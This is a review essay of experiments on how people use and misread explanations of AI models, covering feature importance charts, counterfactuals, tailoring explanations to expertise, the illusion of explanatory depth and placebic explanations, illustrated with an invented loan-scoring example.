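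Seeing how the model worked did help the researchers find its weakness. They could see that the formula placed a very high value on bathrooms, so they invented apartments with too many of them. They were looking for faults and had time to do it, whereas the participants were pricing one apartment after another for a flat fee of $1 to $2.50. A regulator auditing a lender's model is more like the researchers, and a loan officer with a queue of applications is more like the participants, so the same display could help the regulator and distract the loan officer.

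The experiments were short and covered only one kind of model and one subject. Participants with the two-feature version could also see six facts that the model did not use, and they might have treated the model differently if they had known that these facts would barely improve it.

### Compared with no AI, or with AI alone?

Many other experiments have tested whether explanations improve people's decisions, and their results can look much better or worse depending on the comparison. Some compare people who get an AI's prediction and an explanation with people who get no AI help. Any improvement might then come entirely from the prediction, so researchers need a group that gets the prediction alone to learn what the explanation adds.

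A meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled results from nine articles on explainable AI as a decision aid. All the tasks involved sorting cases into categories, such as deciding whether a review was positive. AI predictions with explanations improved people's accuracy by 0.59 standard deviations compared with no AI (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.79). The improvement was 0.07 compared with predictions alone (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30), so the pooled data don't show that adding explanations improved accuracy further.

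Although the average effect is near zero, some explanations may help a good deal and others may do real harm. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that in another study, the true effect of showing an explanation with the prediction, rather than the prediction alone, could lie anywhere between −0.59 and 0.74. Their analysis included only 11 comparisons and 999 observations, too few to identify which explanations help and which harm.

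A later meta-analysis, Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), covered three times as many articles. It compared AI predictions with explanations to no AI (4,589 participants) and to predictions alone (7,706 participants). Explained predictions again improved performance over no AI, but the additional gain over predictions alone was small. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even this small gain may be overstated. The type of explanation (feature importance, a counterfactual or similar examples) made no significant difference.

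Average accuracy doesn't show whether explanations help people catch a model's mistakes. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and its explanations make people 5 percentage points more accurate when it is right but 20 points less accurate when it is wrong. The gain (80% of 5) and the loss (20% of 20) are both 4 points, so average accuracy stays the same even though people are much worse at spotting errors.

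*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) compared people's decisions with no AI, with an AI's prediction alone, and with a prediction and an explanation, and looked separately at the AI's errors. In one task, people judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and the explanations were rules behind the AI's prediction. Participants could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, but the explanations had no significant effect on this. People tended to be more accurate when they saw a prediction, with or without an explanation, and the best predictor of their accuracy was the AI's accuracy.

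### Explanations that people can check against the case

A recent study, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), found some sign that explanations can help with errors. It tested concept bottleneck models, which work in two stages. The model first predicts which of several named concepts are present in a case, such as "time pressure" or "reply request" in an email. It then uses only those concepts to produce a label such as "fraudulent". People can see which concepts the model detected, and in some versions they can change one and see whether the label changes.

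In the study, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and 342 others sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four levels of help and gave no feedback on their answers.

| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
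| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Showing people the concepts led to significantly higher accuracy than no help in both tasks, but not significantly higher accuracy than showing the label alone. In the bird task, the two groups with concepts did significantly better than people with no help, while the label-only group did not. That doesn't show that the concepts helped more than the label alone, because in the direct comparison the difference between 82% and 79% could well be chance.

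Emails the model got wrong were an exception. People who saw the concepts but couldn't change them classified 68% of these correctly, against 55% for people who saw only the label. This is the opposite of the apartment result, but the evidence is weaker. Each participant judged only two such emails, the difference barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.047), and the bird task showed no significant difference of this kind.

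The option to change concepts helped only some people. About a third of those who had it never used it. The others mostly used it sensibly, changing 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong in the bird task and 5% of those it had got right. When Bogani and colleagues excluded people who never changed anything, this group's accuracy on birds rose to 86%, just significantly better than with the label alone (p = 0.049). But people who use the option are probably more attentive to begin with, and the researchers couldn't remove equally inattentive people from the label-only group. They doubt that this fully explains the result, since the same exclusion made no difference with emails.

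Different kinds of mistakes may explain why the concepts seemed to help with emails while the price formula did harm. The apartment model had the right facts but applied a bad rule to them. Its coefficients were the same on every screen, so they gave people no reason to look more closely at any one apartment. A list of concepts changes with each email and can prompt the reader to check the email again. If the model has detected a request for a reply and the email contains none, anyone can see the mistake. No experiment here compared the two kinds of explanation on the same task, so this is only a plausible reading. If it is right, a refused loan applicant could catch a wrong entry in a list of the data the lender held about them, but a list of the weights in the lender's formula might not help them notice that the formula was bad.

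## Should explanations be adjusted to the reader's skill?

A list of weights may not help a refused loan applicant, but an engineer who maintains the lender's model could probably use one. The lender might therefore write each of them a different explanation. It could change the vocabulary, replacing "loans −15" with "having four open loans lowered your score". It could change the amount of detail, for example by adding or omitting the curve for loans. It could also give another kind of information, such as why it considers open loans at all and who approved the rule. An explanation "for beginners" usually changes all three, so it's easy to mistake evidence that one adjustment helps for evidence that another does.

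### What lay users ask for

Most explanation methods describe what a model does with its inputs, but lay users ask for more. *Better Together?* (2024), a paper on AI in public institutions, reports from earlier interviews and similar research that lay users value knowing a system's context, the intention behind it and which institution is responsible. They also need justifications for the designers' choices. None of the invented lender's four explanations justifies a design choice.

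In *Information That Matters* (2024), lay users wanted to know about every stage of a system's life, from technical details to the consequences of putting it into use, so they weren't simply asking for less technical explanations. Their questions also depended on the use case. Some answers are hard to get because institutions make the relevant decisions in private and may deliberately keep them opaque.

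Most explanation methods still require technical expertise, although no-code tools now let people build models without programming. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) added three charts to one such tool and had ten novices and ten experts use them. One chart showed feature importance for the whole model, and another showed it for a single case. The third was a partial dependence plot, which shows how the model's predictions change on average as one input varies.

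At least 80% of participants succeeded at each task. Novices rated the explanations more favourably than experts, who were more critical of their detail and completeness. With only 20 participants, this difference could well be chance (p = 0.082), and ratings don't show which group understood the charts better. A novice may be satisfied with an explanation because they don't notice what is missing. Ratings also didn't differ significantly between the half of participants who worked through the charts one at a time and the half who saw all three together.

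### Faith in numbers that nobody could interpret

A person's training can change how they interpret a model's accuracy score. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) cites an ethnographic study in which business analysts took the score as a measure of whether the model was good or bad, while data scientists thought about which kinds of error it made.

One experiment compared 96 students taking an AI course with 83 lay people from an online work platform. The lay participants had to report having no knowledge of programming or AI. Everyone was 25 or younger, and the two groups had similar levels of education.

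Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and depending on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots, each of which succeeded once and failed once. All three made identical moves. The program controlling them had learned to give every possible action a score, called a Q-value, and always chose the action with the highest score.

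The robots differed only in the text that appeared as they moved. The first robot's text gave reasons for its actions, such as needing to wait for a gap between the boulders. The second robot's text only announced the actions, such as "I will move right". The third robot's text was a list of Q-values to many decimal places, with no labels to show what the numbers were or which action each belonged to.

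Participants then ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly each one was, how confident the participants were that it could do its job, and how willing they were to give it another chance after it failed. They also had to explain each ranking in writing. Since the robots were equally capable, any difference in how intelligent they seemed had to come from the text.

On all five questions, the students preferred the robot that gave reasons. Lay participants ranked it above the announcing robot only for friendliness, and showed no significant preference between the two on the other questions. They ranked the robot that gave numbers below the announcing robot on every question except intelligence, where no robot ranked above the others. Lay participants therefore saw the robot that gave numbers as about as intelligent as the one that gave reasons in plain English, even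 though they couldn't have understood the numbers.

*Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021), an earlier paper on the same experiment, uses the written answers to explain why. Some lay participants thought that anything so hard to understand must be intelligent, and mentioned the numbers' "cryptic incomprehensibility". The students associated numbers with logical thinking, and some wrote that mathematics had "an aura of intelligence". They found the robot with numbers the hardest to understand but still considered it more intelligent, presumably than the announcing robot, since they preferred the robot with reasons overall.

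Many students also wrongly expected to be able to act on the numbers later, even if they couldn't make sense of them yet. A Q-value shows how highly the program rated an action but not why, so the numbers wouldn't have helped anyone find the cause of a failure. The students had taken exams on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that Q-values come from. Their training seems to have made the numbers look useful without leading the students to ask what they meant.

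The evidence of misplaced faith is weaker for the lay group than for the students. Lay participants had less confidence in the robot with numbers than in the announcing robot, and were less willing to give it another chance. They showed faith in numbers only in the intelligence ranking and in their comments. Neither group had to rely on a robot for anything real, and participants had to rank the robots even if they saw little difference between them.

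Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that raw numbers are safe to show to people with technical training. Both groups would have needed to know what the numbers were and what they left out. Ehsan and Riedl suggest asking readers what-if questions to make them think about an explanation instead of just accepting it, but did not test this.

### Do personal characteristics predict understanding?

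Some designers want to go further and adapt explanations to individuals. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, tested whether people's characteristics affect how they respond to explanations, as this idea assumes. They had 149 people check the work of a model that labels internet comments as toxic or non-toxic. The screen highlighted the ten words in each comment that counted most according to LIME and showed each word's weight as a bar. In a comment complaining about political correctness, "bastard" had a weight of 0.829 and no other word had more than 0.03.

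Participants had 20 minutes to review as many of 100 comments as they could, and could correct the model's labels and weights. Afterwards, they rated how much they trusted the system and how well they understood it, and took a 12-question test worth up to 15 points. The researchers looked at whether age, gender, AI experience or any of five personality traits predicted these results or people's engagement with the explanations.

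Hardly any of the eight characteristics predicted any of the four outcomes. Gender and AI experience predicted none. Older participants scored lower on the test, by about 1.7 to 2 points for an age difference of 30 years, depending on what else the analysis included. People who scored higher on openness, a trait that covers curiosity and interest in new ideas, also did worse. The researchers suspect a measurement error, because their ten-question personality test is known to be weak on openness. The result could also be due to chance, since they tested 32 combinations of characteristic and outcome, and one or two would probably reach significance even if no characteristic mattered. Age and personality together accounted for only about 11% of the variation in test scores.

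The null result for AI experience is informative only about people with little experience. Participants rated their own experience from 0 to 10. A confidence interval calculated from the published standard error suggests that each extra point of experience is associated with a change in test score between a loss of 0.6 points and a gain of 0.3. Ratings from 1 to 4 cover 95% of the sample, and across that range the average score is unlikely to rise by more than about 1 point out of 15. Nobody rated their experience above 6, so the study can't show how experts would have done.

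The study also didn't test tailoring, because everyone saw the same kind of explanation. Newcomers might understand a plain version best and experienced users a technical one, but both groups might score the same on a version in between. A study like this one would then find no effect of experience, even though tailoring would help both groups.

Older participants did worse, but this may have been for reasons that changing the explanation would not fix, such as the time limit. The study had no group without explanations, so there is no way to tell.

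Nimmo and colleagues also raise a practical objection to personalization that doesn't depend on the null result. People would have to fill in a questionnaire before a system could adapt to their personality, and researchers don't yet know what to change for an older reader, for example. Nimmo and colleagues recommend starting with larger differences, such as those between data scientists, specialists in other fields and regulators. They also mention traits they did not measure that may matter more, including the ability to read graphs. Research on chatbots' reasoning text has similarly found that education and AI experience did not help people read it.

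### Explanations that a language model writes for an audience

A language model can easily rewrite an explanation for every reader, but the result may not suit the reader. Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Prompt*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to explain two plans that divide jobs between robots and people, one for a construction site and one for a farm. They specified whether the reader was an AI expert, a specialist in finance or administration, or a non-expert, and chose from two levels of detail, two tones and three formats. Using every combination gave 36 texts per plan. Five academics with a background in computer science then guessed the intended reader of each of the 72 texts.

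| Intended reader | Correct guesses, construction | Correct guesses, farm |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert | 44% | 90% |
| Finance or administration | 55% | 57% |
| Non-expert | 37% | 23% |

Random guessing between the three audiences would be right 33% of the time, or less if people sometimes chose the "unsure" option. The guesses about non-expert texts were therefore hardly better than chance for one plan and perhaps worse than chance for the other. Each percentage comes from about 60 guesses by the same five people, none of whom was a non-expert.

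The study's design also made the non-expert texts hard to recognise. The researchers used every combination of settings, so they requested a technical and formal tone for half of the texts meant for non-experts. They also required every text to explain the Pareto front, the set of plans that can't become cheaper without becoming less likely to succeed. Vázquez and colleagues think terms like this may have made texts seem written for AI experts. The model could vary the wording and length, but it had to give everyone much the same kind of information.

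In a separate survey, 32 people read an explanation, chose the level of detail, tone and format they preferred, and then got a new version. Readers didn't always perceive the settings as the researchers intended. For the construction plan, 12 of the 19 people who first got a text meant to be highly detailed described it as a summary.

Choosing the settings didn't clearly help non-experts. Of the 13 surveyed, six rated the level of detail higher in the new version of the construction explanation and six rated it lower. This comparison is rough because participants first rated whether the detail was appropriate and later whether it was better. Most participants said the new version helped them understand the plan, but the researchers did not test whether it had.

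A language model may be more useful for adding an explanation to a chart that people find hard to read. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts, including a feature importance plot for credit risk and a heat map of a suspected fault on a circuit board. Each participant saw every chart once on its own and once with an explanation written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The explanation covered what the chart was, how to read it and what it showed in this case, and gave an example or analogy.

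With the text, people's average rating of their own understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a 5-point scale, and their trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both ratings rose for all seven charts, although the rise in trust was not significant for one.

The researchers asked for a single version of these texts for non-technical users, engineers and decision-makers. People who seldom used explanation tools reported larger gains in understanding, and gained more trust, than those who used such tools often. But people who used AI more often in everyday life gained more trust than people who used it less. A designer who asks only whether someone has "AI experience" would therefore miss the difference between using AI and using explanation tools, which seems to matter.

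Frequent users of explanation tools also rated their understanding higher to begin with, so they had less room to improve. Fifty-nine percent of participants said they used such tools at least weekly. That seems high for people recruited online, and some may have misunderstood the question.

Truss and colleagues did not test whether participants read the charts correctly. This is a serious gap, because self-rated and tested understanding were practically unrelated in the experiment with toxic comments (a correlation of 0.01). The rise in trust may also have little to do with understanding. The text about the circuit board mentioned that heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which gives even someone who can't read the chart a reason to trust the system. Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with a text, a difference that could be due to chance, so they may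 have skimmed the text or paid less attention to the chart.

### Vocabulary, amount or kind of information?

To find out whether tailoring works, researchers must give readers with different levels of skill at least two versions of an explanation, and test whether each group understands the version meant for it better than any other. None of these studies did that. Ehsan and colleagues came closest, with two groups and three kinds of text, but they measured opinions rather than understanding.

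Simpler vocabulary has the least evidence behind it of these adjustments, though it is probably the one most designers think of first. The study of task plans varied the tone but did not test comprehension, and the chart study added a text instead of rewording one. Plain words still seem a sensible default, since an expert would lose little if a plain description came first. Designers can then use plain language for everyone without working out who is an expert.

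The evidence that the amount of explanation matters is better, but it doesn't support automatically giving lay users less. Extra teaching helped the radio listeners, while extra coefficients made the apartment model harder to predict. Neither study compared lay users with experts, so they don't show that the right amount depends on skill.

The case for adjusting the kind of information is the strongest, although it rests on what people ask for, not on what they understand once they have it. It also supports sorting readers by what they need to do more than by skill. A machine learning engineer refused by the lender needs to know which data it used, as any other applicant would, to contest the decision. An employee who checks the lender's model for discrimination needs figures on how it treats different groups, even if they have no technical training. They would need clear labels on those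 figures, and the engineer might too, judging by the students who admired the unlabelled Q-values.

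## What do people wrongly infer from an accurate explanation?

People can draw the wrong conclusion from an explanation even when its words are plain and its labels are clear. Suppose the refused applicant in the loan example sees "loans −15" on the importance chart and thinks, "Loans counted against me, so I should have more." The chart is accurate, but the conclusion is wrong, because a fifth loan would lower the score from 32 to 27.

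The same reasoning gives the right answer for the other bar, "years −8", because another year of on-time payments would add 4 points. An applicant who skips the note about the typical applicant sees two bars pointing the same way and has no reason to treat them differently. But a bar's sign only shows whether the applicant's current value raised or lowered the score compared with the typical applicant, not what a higher value would do. Using the sign to predict the effect of a higher value is over-interpretation, even for years, where the prediction is right.

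Some people treat feature importance charts as advice. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of which explanations suit end users, all participants understood feature importance intuitively. One, thinking about a health prediction, said it showed the most important factors, "so you could target the biggest factors". She assumed that these factors cause the outcome. *EUCA* warns that most models only capture correlations, so changing an important factor may do nothing for a person's actual health.

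### Can readers tell what an explanation leaves out?

*Helpful, Misleading or Confusing* (Small, Xuan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes people who know what information an explanation lacks from people who are unaware of its limits, and proposes quiz questions to tell them apart. In one, a loan applicant learns that the lender refused them because of their income, and has to judge whether income was the strongest factor, with "can't say" as one of the possible answers.

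Xuan and colleagues then ran a test of this kind for *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom reported no or negligible knowledge of machine learning. Participants read about a system that predicts whether someone has a high risk of a chronic disease from seven measurements, such as glucose level and body mass index (BMI). About half got explanations of a decision tree, and the rest got explanations of a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Both models are simple enough that the explanations matched them exactly, so inaccuracy can't account for the misreadings.

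Everyone saw four explanations, each for a different disease and patient:

- a bar chart of global feature importance
- a decision surface, which is a map of how one person's prediction changes as two inputs vary and the others stay fixed
- a counterfactual explanation
- the full model, as a tree diagram or as an equation with a table of its weights.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation contained the answer to one of them. The other was relevant, but the explanation didn't settle it, so the correct answer was "cannot infer". The table paraphrases the second kind of statement, from the decision tree version.

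| Explanation | Statement it doesn't settle | Correct on the settled statement | Correct on the unsettled statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | BMI and glucose influenced this person's result most | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | A higher BMI and age raise the predicted risk | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | BMI and glucose influenced this person's result most | 53% | 39% |
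| Full model | Blood pressure had the most impact on this person's result | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are estimates from the published regression coefficients. Random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time. Only the counterfactual result is higher, and the difference could be due to chance. With the other three explanations, people did worse than guessing because they tended to pick "true" or "false".

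Part of this may be a general reluctance to answer "cannot infer", which can feel like admitting defeat. On average, participants chose it for 1.9 of the eight statements, although it was correct for four. They also seem to have had little idea when it applied. By the same estimates, they chose it about 28% of the time when it was right and 19% of the time when it was wrong.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, averaging 72 for the settled statements and 67 for the unsettled ones. This was a small drop considering how much worse the answers were. On the settled statements, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong, for all four explanations. On the unsettled ones, people who wrongly answered "true" or "false" were more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer", significantly so for feature importance and the full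 model. Xuan and colleagues describe this as overconfidence. That is probably right, but someone who thinks "I can't tell from this" may also report low confidence because they feel they don't know the answer.

### Do easier explanations mislead more?

Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand most easily are also the ones they misread most. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that people misread explanations in general.

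The regression compares each explanation with the full model, which participants rated the hardest to understand, more than two points below the decision surface on a 7-point scale. On the unsettled statements, people misread the counterfactual significantly less often than the full model, while neither the decision surface nor the importance chart differed significantly from it. Participants had also rated counterfactuals 1.4 points easier to understand than the full model, so this result goes against the claim.

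Each explanation of a model also came with only one unsettled statement, so it is hard to tell whether the explanation or the statement misled people. The fairest comparison is between the decision surface and the counterfactual, because they shared a statement in the decision tree version. More people understood the decision surface than the counterfactual, and more people misread it, as expected if the claim is true.

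People could judge the statement about the importance chart without seeing the chart. Many know from ordinary health advice that diabetes is more common among older and heavier people, and they may have answered "true" for that reason. The statement about the full model is debatable too. A reader who has the whole model can calculate the effect of any change, but whether they can tell which measurement had "the most impact" depends on what that phrase means.

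The claim doesn't seem to hold for individual readers either. Participants who got more of the settled statements right did about as well on the unsettled ones as everyone else. If understanding an explanation made people over-interpret it, these participants should have done worse on the unsettled statements. So designers have no good reason to make an explanation harder to read in the hope that people will be more careful with it.

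### What people assume when information is missing

A quiz shows that people draw unsupported conclusions but not how they reach them. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no formal training in machine learning. They showed each person the case of "Alex", whose request for a higher credit limit had received a score of 31 from a neural network with six inputs.

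Participants saw three local explanations of this score, one at a time: feature importance, a counterfactual and ICE curves. With each one, they had to answer the same four questions and say how they had arrived at their answers:

- Which three inputs had the biggest impact on the score?
- Did the current value of a particular input help or hurt?
- If that input increased, would the score go up or down?
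- What could Alex change to get a score of 50?

None of the explanations contains enough information to answer all four questions. Participants usually read the information correctly, but when it didn't include the answer, they rarely noticed and instead made an assumption about how the explanation worked.

| Explanation | What people tried to learn from it | What they assumed | People (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
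| Local feature importance | What a higher value would do | The sign and size of a contribution show the effect of changing that input | 4 |
| Local feature importance | What to change | The signs show which way to change each input | 3 |
| Counterfactual | Which inputs mattered most | The inputs in the smallest change are the most important | 7 |
| Counterfactual | Whether the current value helped or hurt | The direction of the suggested change shows this | 4 |
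| Counterfactual | What a higher value would do | The effect continues in the same direction past the suggested value | 1 |
| ICE curve | Which inputs mattered most | Large or steep curves belong to important inputs | 9 |
| ICE curve | Whether the current value helped or hurt | The curve's position at the current value shows this | 6 |
| ICE curve | How the model treats other applicants | Their curves have the same trends | 9 |

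Like the imaginary loan applicant, one participant said of the inputs with negative contributions that "their values were low and we need to increase them". Another said that the payment rate "has the steepest curve so it affected the current result the most".

The lender's rule shows how these assumptions can go wrong. An applicant with 4 years of payments and 4 loans scores 36. The payment record adds 16 points and the loans subtract 10. Closing two loans is the smallest change that leads to approval, so a counterfactual would mention only the loans. An applicant who concluded that the loans mattered most would underrate their payment record. If they also assumed that closing more loans would keep raising their score, they might close all four, score 41 and be refused again.

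Readers can similarly mistake two inputs for equally important when their curves span the same number of points. For the original applicant, the curve for loans runs between 27 and 47, and a curve for years would run between 20 and 40, so both span 20 points. In the comparison with a typical applicant, however, loans account for 15 of the missing points and years for only 8. The results differ because the curves cover every value the applicant might have, while the importance chart covers only the difference between this applicant and the typical one.

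In this example, an applicant who assumed that the lender's curves have the same shape for everyone would be right, but only by luck. Neither the quiz nor the interviews measured how often people's unsupported conclusions were false. In the quiz, answering "true" counted as a mistake if the explanation gave no grounds for the statement, even if the statement was true of the model. That is a reasonable way to test whether people can recognise an explanation's scope, but a lender can't use the error rates to work out how many customers would act on a false belief.

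The interview questions may also have encouraged people to guess. Someone asked to name the three most important inputs using only the curves will probably assume that the curves contain the answer. But most people also guessed in the quiz, which gave them a way to avoid guessing, so the wording of the interview questions probably isn't the only reason. With nine people, the counts in the table show which assumptions occur but not how common they are.

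Xuan and colleagues call such explanations *leaky*, a term from software development, where a leaky abstraction is a simplified view of a system that hides details its users turn out to need. An explanation is leaky if readers can't interpret it correctly without knowing something it hides. For example, each bar in an importance chart is a comparison with some reference, and readers who don't know this make an assumption of their own.

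The idea is useful because it attributes misreadings partly to the explanation, but it doesn't distinguish bad explanations from good ones. Every simplification leaves something out, and whether that matters depends on the reader's question. An applicant who only wants to know how to get approved can use the counterfactual without knowing how the lender generated it. The same counterfactual becomes leaky when the applicant tries to work out from it which input mattered most.

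### Why people don't notice the gaps

People often think they know how something works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants in their study rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower than they had at the start. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

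*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarizes four proposed reasons for the illusion. People overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen. They mistake knowing the names of a system's parts for knowing how the system works. They can't easily tell what a complete explanation would include, and they seldom practise giving one. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that the illusion also arises because people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Importance charts seem especially likely to make people mistake knowing names for understanding, because the charts label every input without showing how the inputs combine.

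Chromik and colleagues tested whether explanations of AI can produce this illusion. Forty people took part with a moderator on a video call, and 107 others did so online by themselves. Most said they had no practical knowledge of AI. Participants played private lenders and looked at a table of 16 loan requests, each with an AI's estimate of the risk of default. Each cell was coloured by its Shapley value, which measures how much that entry raised or lowered the estimate. Participants could also load other requests or invent one of their own.

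After exploring for up to ten minutes, participants described in writing how the model worked. They then answered eight questions about what it would predict and saw how they had done. At each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

The online group had already rated itself 4.33 before seeing any explanations. Its average rose to 4.75 with the coloured table, changed little after the writing (4.61) or the test (4.63), and fell to 3.64 when participants saw their results. The moderated group's average fell from 4.60 to 3.95 after the writing and finished at 3.73. The online group answered 2.7 of the eight questions correctly and the moderated group 2.9, compared with 1.9 expected from guessing.

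This is good evidence that people overrate what they learn from such a table, but only part of it resembles the original illusion. People who hear that they got fewer than three of eight questions right will probably lower their rating of their own understanding, whatever the subject. The drop in the moderated group's ratings after writing is stronger evidence of the illusion, because nobody had yet told them how well they understood the model. The online group, which spent less time writing, showed no such drop. The ratings and the test also measured somewhat different things. A rating of 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the inputs, and someone could know this and still be unable to predict the model's output.

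Chromik and colleagues asked six of the moderated participants to think aloud. All six realized that the inputs interacted, but they often misjudged by how much. Some generalized from a few striking cases, concluding for example that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed that another input, such as gender, also mattered. Some assumed that an input's effect must run in one direction, and called the AI illogical when it didn't. Someone who assumes this would also have trouble with the invented lender, whose score is highest at two loans.

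The illusion may get stronger when an explanation comes from a source people regard as an authority. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that people may mistake a source's shallow account for a deep explanation, and that this could become more common as information gets easier to obtain. This is a prediction rather than an experimental result.

### Filling the gaps with human reasons

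The illusion of explanatory depth may explain why people overlook missing information, but not what they conclude in its place. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people interpret explanations of AI with the concepts they use to explain human behaviour. When we explain why a person did something, we usually refer to how they saw the situation, what led them to see it that way, and what else affected the outcome. We also have in mind something that could have happened instead.

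Their main example is a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on the camera made the software classify a 20 km/h sign as a 50 km/h sign, so the car drove too fast and lost control at a bump in the road. The wrong classification, caused by the debris, corresponds to how a person sees the situation. The bump contributed to the crash but didn't affect the classification. With a clean camera, the software would have read the sign correctly.

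Explanations of AI usually leave out at least one of these elements. Suppose a model rates the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive and highlights "Mexican" as important. The highlighting doesn't show whether the model treats the word as a nationality or as a type of food. A reader who assumes nationality may expect "Indian" to matter as much in another review, while one who assumes food may expect the same of "fish". A reader who assumes wrongly will be surprised by how the model behaves.

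This account suggests that applicants in the loan example will look for a reason a human lender might have. A bank employee who marked someone down for having four loans would probably be worried about debt and would prefer that they had none. The invented lender's rule gives a higher score for two loans than for none, so an applicant who imagined the employee's reasoning would misjudge what to do. The account would also explain why all the music listeners in the experiment by Kulesza and colleagues thought the recommender had information it lacked, such as the tone of the singer's voice, which a friend recommending the songs would have heard.

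Jacovi and colleagues support their proposal with earlier research on how people explain behaviour, but they didn't test it on readers of AI explanations. It also doesn't account for every misreading in the interviews. Someone who thinks a steep curve means the input is important is making an assumption about a chart, and may not be imagining a human decision-maker.

### Accepting explanations that contain nothing

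If people can accept an explanation with no information in it, they are unlikely to notice when a real one lacks the fact they want. In an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people who were about to use a library copier. For small jobs, 60% agreed when the researcher gave no reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies," which told people nothing new, 93% agreed.

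*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar experiment with a mock nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, but the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

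Eight of the ten people with empty explanations agreed that they had understood how the app processed the data and reached its results, as did six of the ten with real explanations and two of the ten with none. Nobody without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did.

The salad result is weaker evidence than it looks. A difference of four to none between groups of ten would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The supposedly empty text at lunch also included a promise, "you will reach the best result with the recommendation", and the four who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have been responding to that promise, which the group without explanations never saw. The ratings of understanding are better evidence that an empty explanation can satisfy people.

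Other experiments show that people don't accept just any explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (*My, my, how can I resist you?*) asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants tended to go with their own intuition, and bogus explanations made them less likely to follow the AI. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, 2019) found that people in an image classification task underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

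One possible reason for the difference is that people could compare those explanations with a song or an image in front of them, while "necessary for the algorithm" gives them nothing to check. Most of the assumptions in the interviews are also hard to check this way. For example, someone who thinks a negative bar in Alex's importance chart means "increase this" can't tell from the chart whether that's right. They would have to try the change and see what happened.

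### Training doesn't prevent these mistakes

All 30 people in the nutrition experiment had a background in IT, so they might have been expected to notice that the explanations they found satisfying were empty. Data scientists have reportedly misread explanations too. Chromik and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and collaborators in which data scientists and machine learning engineers took the charts from explanation tools at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in data and models. Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dennis Collaris and collaborators in which practitioners' expectations of local feature importance didn't consistently match the methods' assumptions.

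The quiz provides only weak evidence about whether education or technical training helps. People with more education did slightly better on the unsettled statements, by about 0.17 correct answers out of four for each step up in qualifications. Neither a technical background nor self-rated knowledge of machine learning made a significant difference. But only 7 of the 200 participants claimed at least moderate knowledge, so the quiz can't show how specialists would have done.

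*Understanding, fast and shallow* cites studies that found the illusion of explanatory depth in experts as well as novices. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) describes lay people's understanding of how the world works as coarse and full of gaps, and adds that scientists may not be very different.

Technical training presumably still helps with some of this, though none of these studies gave specialists and lay users the same test of what an explanation leaves out. But people can know how models work without knowing how a particular chart was made.

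Even researchers who study these mistakes can find it hard to tell how much an explanation shows. In the interviews, all nine participants added up the effects shown on separate ICE curves to work out how Alex could reach a score of 50. Xuan and colleagues count how Alex could reach that score as a question the curves can answer. But adding the effects is only reliable if the inputs don't interact. The inputs may well interact in a neural network like the one that scored Alex, and the curves for a single applicant don't show whether they do.

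## Can these misreadings be corrected?

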